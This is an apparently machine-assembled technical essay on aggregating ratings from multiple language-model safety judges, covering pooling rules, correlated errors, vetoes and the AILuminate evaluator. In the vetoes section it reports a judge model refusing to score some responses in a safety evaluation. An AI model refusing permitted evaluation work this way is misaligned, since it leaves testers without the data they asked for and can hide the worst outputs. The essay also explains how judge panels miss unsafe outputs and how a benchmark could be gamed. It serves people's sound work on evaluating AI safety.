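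Raters sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, not because of noise or a missed fault. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied people who labeled posts as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words behind their choice. When raters chose different labels, their highlights overlapped about as much as when they agreed (0.586 and 0.568 on average). They had apparently read the same content but applied different thresholds. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) likewise attributes experts' disagreement about mental-health safety to different clinical frameworks. No mean can resolve such a conflict, so the tester has to decide which standard applies.

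### Three judges and one output

Suppose three judges give the probability that an output is safe as 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05.

| Rule | Combined probability that the output is safe |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.980 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.864 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.673 |
| Geometric mean | 0.365 |
| Exponential mean, b = 0.1 | 0.160 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.136 |
| Minimum | 0.050 |

The mean of log-odds is the quasi-arithmetic mean with generator log(x/(1 − x)). It converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. It hides a dissenting evaluator more than any other mean in the table, though less than the median does.

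On the log-odds scale, the three judges' ratings are 4.60, 3.89 and −2.94. Even odds are at 0, so both confident judges' ratings are further from 0 than the dissenter's. The generator's Arrow-Pratt measure is (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)), which is 18.9 at 0.05 but −49 at 0.98. The mean is therefore more sensitive to low values when all the probabilities are below one half, and to high values when all are above it.

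The log-odds pool also responds strongly to overconfidence. If the second judge reports 0.999 instead of 0.98 without having seen anything new, the pool rises to 0.945, while the arithmetic mean rises only to 0.680. The third judge, who dissents, could exploit this sensitivity by reporting one in a million instead of 0.05, which would lower the log-odds pool to 0.145 but the arithmetic mean only to 0.657.

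### The case for log-odds, and against

One advantage of log-odds pooling is that it treats "safe" and "unsafe" alike. The judges' probabilities that the output is unsafe are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.95, which pool to 0.136, exactly one minus the pooled probability of "safe", 0.864. The geometric mean lacks this symmetry, as the forum discussion *aggregating forecasts* points out. It gives 0.365 for "safe" and 0.058 for "unsafe", which do not add up to 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the log-odds pool again. The arithmetic mean is also symmetric, so symmetry is an argument only against the plain geometric mean.

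Averaging log-odds has a clearer advantage over the arithmetic mean when new evidence arrives. Suppose all three judges learn of a test result that they agree is four times as likely if the output is unsafe. Each judge's odds of "safe" fall by a factor of four, and so do the pooled odds, so the pooled probability of "safe" is 0.613 whether the tester pools before or after the update. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) call this property external Bayesianity in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. The arithmetic mean lacks it, giving 0.633 if each judge updates first and 0.340 if the tester updates the mean. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that under certain assumptions geometric pooling gives the same answer as a full Bayesian response to the experts' opinions, and that when the experts share a prior, linear pooling can do so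 only in trivial cases.

The lower figure of 0.340 is sensible, though, if exactly one judge is right and nobody knows which. The dissenter would have expected the new evidence, so the tester should trust the dissenter more. Updating the mean does this automatically, raising the dissenter's weight from one third to 65%.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the arithmetic mean for this situation and objects that averaging log odds can violate the rules of probability. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, one of which must happen, and each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the figure for one outcome then depends on whether the experts were also asked about the others.

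In reply, a commenter simulated experts who had watched the same events for different lengths of time. Averaging log-odds did better in this simulation, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from the better-informed experts. In forecasting, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that logarithmic pooling often outperforms linear pooling.

In safety ratings, a judge who sees no fault may not have looked in the right place, so a 0.99 probability of "safe" is weak evidence that the judge is well informed. The arithmetic mean is therefore the safer default. With three judges, the mean probability of "unsafe" is always at least a third of the dissenter's figure, so here it is at least 0.317. The log-odds pool has no such minimum.

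A cautious tester can also lower the threshold for blocking an output instead of distorting the probability. If releasing an unsafe output is 20 times as bad as blocking a safe one, blocking is better whenever the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. Even the log-odds pool's 13.6% is well above that.

### From scoring rules to means

Neyman and Roughgarden connect the choice of pool to how one would pay a forecaster. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief always gives the highest expected payment. For a stated probability p of "safe", let g(p) be the payment if the output turns out safe minus the payment if it turns out unsafe. Neyman and Roughgarden propose using g as the generator.

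The two best-known scoring rules lead to the two best-known pools. The quadratic rule gives a score of 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the output is safe and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it is not. The difference, 4p − 2, is linear in p, so the pool is the arithmetic mean. The logarithmic rule gives log p if the output is safe and log(1 − p) if it is not. The difference is log(p/(1 − p)), so the pool is the mean of log-odds.

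The main justification for the matching pool involves a contractor who combines three judges' forecasts into one. The contractor is paid for that forecast according to a scoring rule, and pays each judge a third of what the rule would give that judge. Under the logarithmic rule, the matching pool gives a 0.864 probability that the output is safe, and reporting it earns a profit of 0.862 whether the output is safe or not. Reporting the arithmetic mean, 0.673, earns 1.74 if the output is unsafe but only 0.61 if it is safe. Any report other than the matching pool lowers the profit in one of the two cases, so the matching pool gives the highest guaranteed profit.

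The choice of rule is still a value judgment. A tester who regards probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 as very different should prefer the logarithmic rule, and one who regards them as nearly the same should prefer the quadratic rule.

We can also start with a mean and find a scoring rule that matches it. For the geometric mean, one such rule gives a judge who reports a probability p that the output is safe a score of log p − p if it is safe and −p if it is unsafe. The judge loses at most 1 for rating an unsafe output as safe, but the loss for rating a safe output as unsafe has no limit. An honest judge would therefore give a very low p only with strong evidence, which is why the geometric mean gives low values so much weight. Few language-model judges face any such penalty for a false alarm, so the tester should check how often their very low ratings are right before relying on this argument.

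Neyman and Roughgarden also generalize Kolmogorov's axioms to weighted experts and show how to learn the weights. With the matching pool, the combined forecast's score is a concave function of the weights, so a simple step-by-step method approaches the best fixed weights if the scoring rule is bounded. The method requires the true outcome each time, so applying it to safety ratings would take a steady supply of labeled cases.

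### A dial for strictness

Meshkov's power-mean method combines one judge's verdicts on the separate statements in an answer, but a tester could use the same method to combine ratings from several judges. For the three judges above, it gives 0.057 at its strictest setting and 0.953 at its most lenient.

Meshkov also replaced the power mean with the arithmetic mean and changed nothing else, which lowered the rank correlation with human ratings of faithfulness only from 0.667 to 0.663. Reducing the judge's verdict levels from five to two had a much larger effect, cutting the correlation on relevance from 0.480 to 0.236. RAGAS, an existing tool that takes the arithmetic mean of yes-or-no verdicts, scored 0.676 on faithfulness and 0.411 on relevance. Asking judges for graded ratings may therefore improve agreement with people more than refining the mean would.

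### When any judge can flag an output

A tester who wants to avoid missing unsafe outputs can flag an output whenever at least one judge flags it. If a pass counts as 1 and a flag as 0, this rule takes the minimum of the verdicts. Suppose five judges each flag 5% of safe outputs and miss 30% of unsafe ones. If their errors are independent, the rule flags 22.6% of safe outputs (1 − 0.95⁵) and misses 0.24% of unsafe ones (0.3⁵).

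Correlated errors improve the first figure but make the second much worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models correlated votes with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each item has its own chance of error, shared by all judges. The table uses this model with a correlation of 0.39.

| Flags required | False alarms, independent | Misses, independent | False alarms, correlated | Misses, correlated |
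|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.24% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 6.5% | 16.2% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.12% | 16.3% | 3.5% | 26.9% |

When the judges' errors are correlated, all five miss the same unsafe output 30 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A majority vote misses 26.9% of unsafe outputs, only slightly less than the 30% that a single judge misses.

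Even the correlated figure may be too optimistic, because Afrin and Shihab note that the correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose that all five judges miss the same 14.3% of unsafe outputs, and that each independently misses 18.3% of the others. Each judge still misses 30% overall, and the correlation between any two is still 0.39, but the share of unsafe outputs that all five miss is now 14.3% instead of 7.3%. The tester therefore has to measure how often all the judges miss the same output, using outputs known to be unsafe.

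The rule is better for screening outputs than for measuring a failure rate. If 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe and the judges' errors are independent, the five judges flag 23.4% of all outputs, and only about one flag in 23 is correct. So many false flags may be acceptable if a person reviews every flag, but publishing 23.4% as the failure rate would be badly misleading.

### How much a panel adds

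*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.39. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labeled. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, by the same formula that gives the effective number of reward models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

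Kohli's panel got 72.0% right, against 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent judges with the same error rates. Better ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap, even when it could use the correct answers to set the weights. Choosing models from different developers did not ensure independence, since the two models in each of the three most strongly correlated pairs came from different developers. Human labels were more independent, with ten equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

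Other panels also provided less independent evidence than their size suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent made a difference between responses look statistically significant in 79% of small samples, compared with 52% when the test counted each pair of responses once. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt that were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each individual judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), average bias fell as the panel grew from one judge to five, and adding the second judge reduced it most. A small panel is therefore often worthwhile, but unanimous approval from a large one is much weaker evidence of safety than the number of votes implies.

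### Vetoes in practice

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a veto that needs several votes. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged one another's feedback. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges voted against it caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones.

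The veto also estimated how often each model's feedback was valid more accurately than majority voting did. Its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. But this accuracy depends on its errors cancelling out. If 93% of a model's comments are valid, the veto wrongly rejects about 4.2% of all comments and wrongly accepts about 4.8%, so its estimate of 93.7% is nearly right even though it accepts more than two thirds of the invalid comments. A panel can therefore give an accurate safety score and still miss most failures.

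If the tester knows the judges' error rates, they can correct the score without a veto. Let g be the true share of valid items, a the share of valid items that a judge accepts, and c the share of invalid items that it rejects. The judge accepts a share P = g·a + (1 − g)·(1 − c) of all items, and the tester can solve this equation for g. Jain and colleagues fitted it to all 14 judges at once, using human labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, and reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. With a = 0.96 and c = 0.25, an error of one point in P changes g by almost five points, so a correction based on a single lenient judge would be fragile.

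Combining ratings also requires a rule for missing verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' data, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unusable, and the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points before they repaired some of these verdicts. In safety tests, verdicts may not be missing at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two judges in Emmerson and colleagues' index, refused to score 12 of the responses sampled to compare judges with people. If judges refuse most often when an output is harmful, counting refusals as abstentions hides the worst cases, so it is safer to send those outputs to a human reviewer.

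In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) studied the strictest veto, in which a jury accepts a database query only if every member calls it correct. They tested every possible jury drawn from six models on 492 queries, which they checked by running them on ten databases. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. Results also depended on which models were in the jury, and one model could not tell its own correct queries from its wrong ones at all.

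A veto suits judges that are too lenient, but some safety judges are too strict. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked one judge's labels on 500 responses. The judge had missed 3 of the 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the dangerous topic harmlessly. Giving more such judges a veto would add false alarms and could prevent at most three misses in this sample.

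### The evaluator behind AILuminate

*AILuminate* relies on several judge models, partly because a single one might favor systems from its own developer. Some are open models that MLCommons fine-tuned for the benchmark, and others are general models with specially written prompts. Each has an adjustable threshold that trades false alarms against misses. MLCommons chose the rule for combining their verdicts mainly to minimize the rate at which violating responses pass as safe, and also to make results repeatable.

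The rule and the models are secret because a developer could otherwise use the ensemble as a filter and earn a perfect score without being fully safe. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether one dissenting judge is enough to flag a response. The labels in the fine-tuning data also came from a majority vote among three people, so a violation that only one of them noticed was labeled safe.

An evaluator that misses few violations has a high rate of false alarms. Comparing each system with a reference system reduces the effect of these false alarms, but they still push the ratio of the two systems' violation rates toward 1. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 2% of safe responses, and the reference system's true violation rate is 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.1% then appears to violate at 0.70 times the reference rate and is graded Good instead of Very Good. A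 system with a true rate of 3% appears to violate at 1.66 times the reference rate and is graded Fair instead of Poor.

The comparison does not protect against false alarms for the top grade, because that grade has an absolute limit. A system that never gave a violating response would miss the top grade if it received thirteen false alarms.
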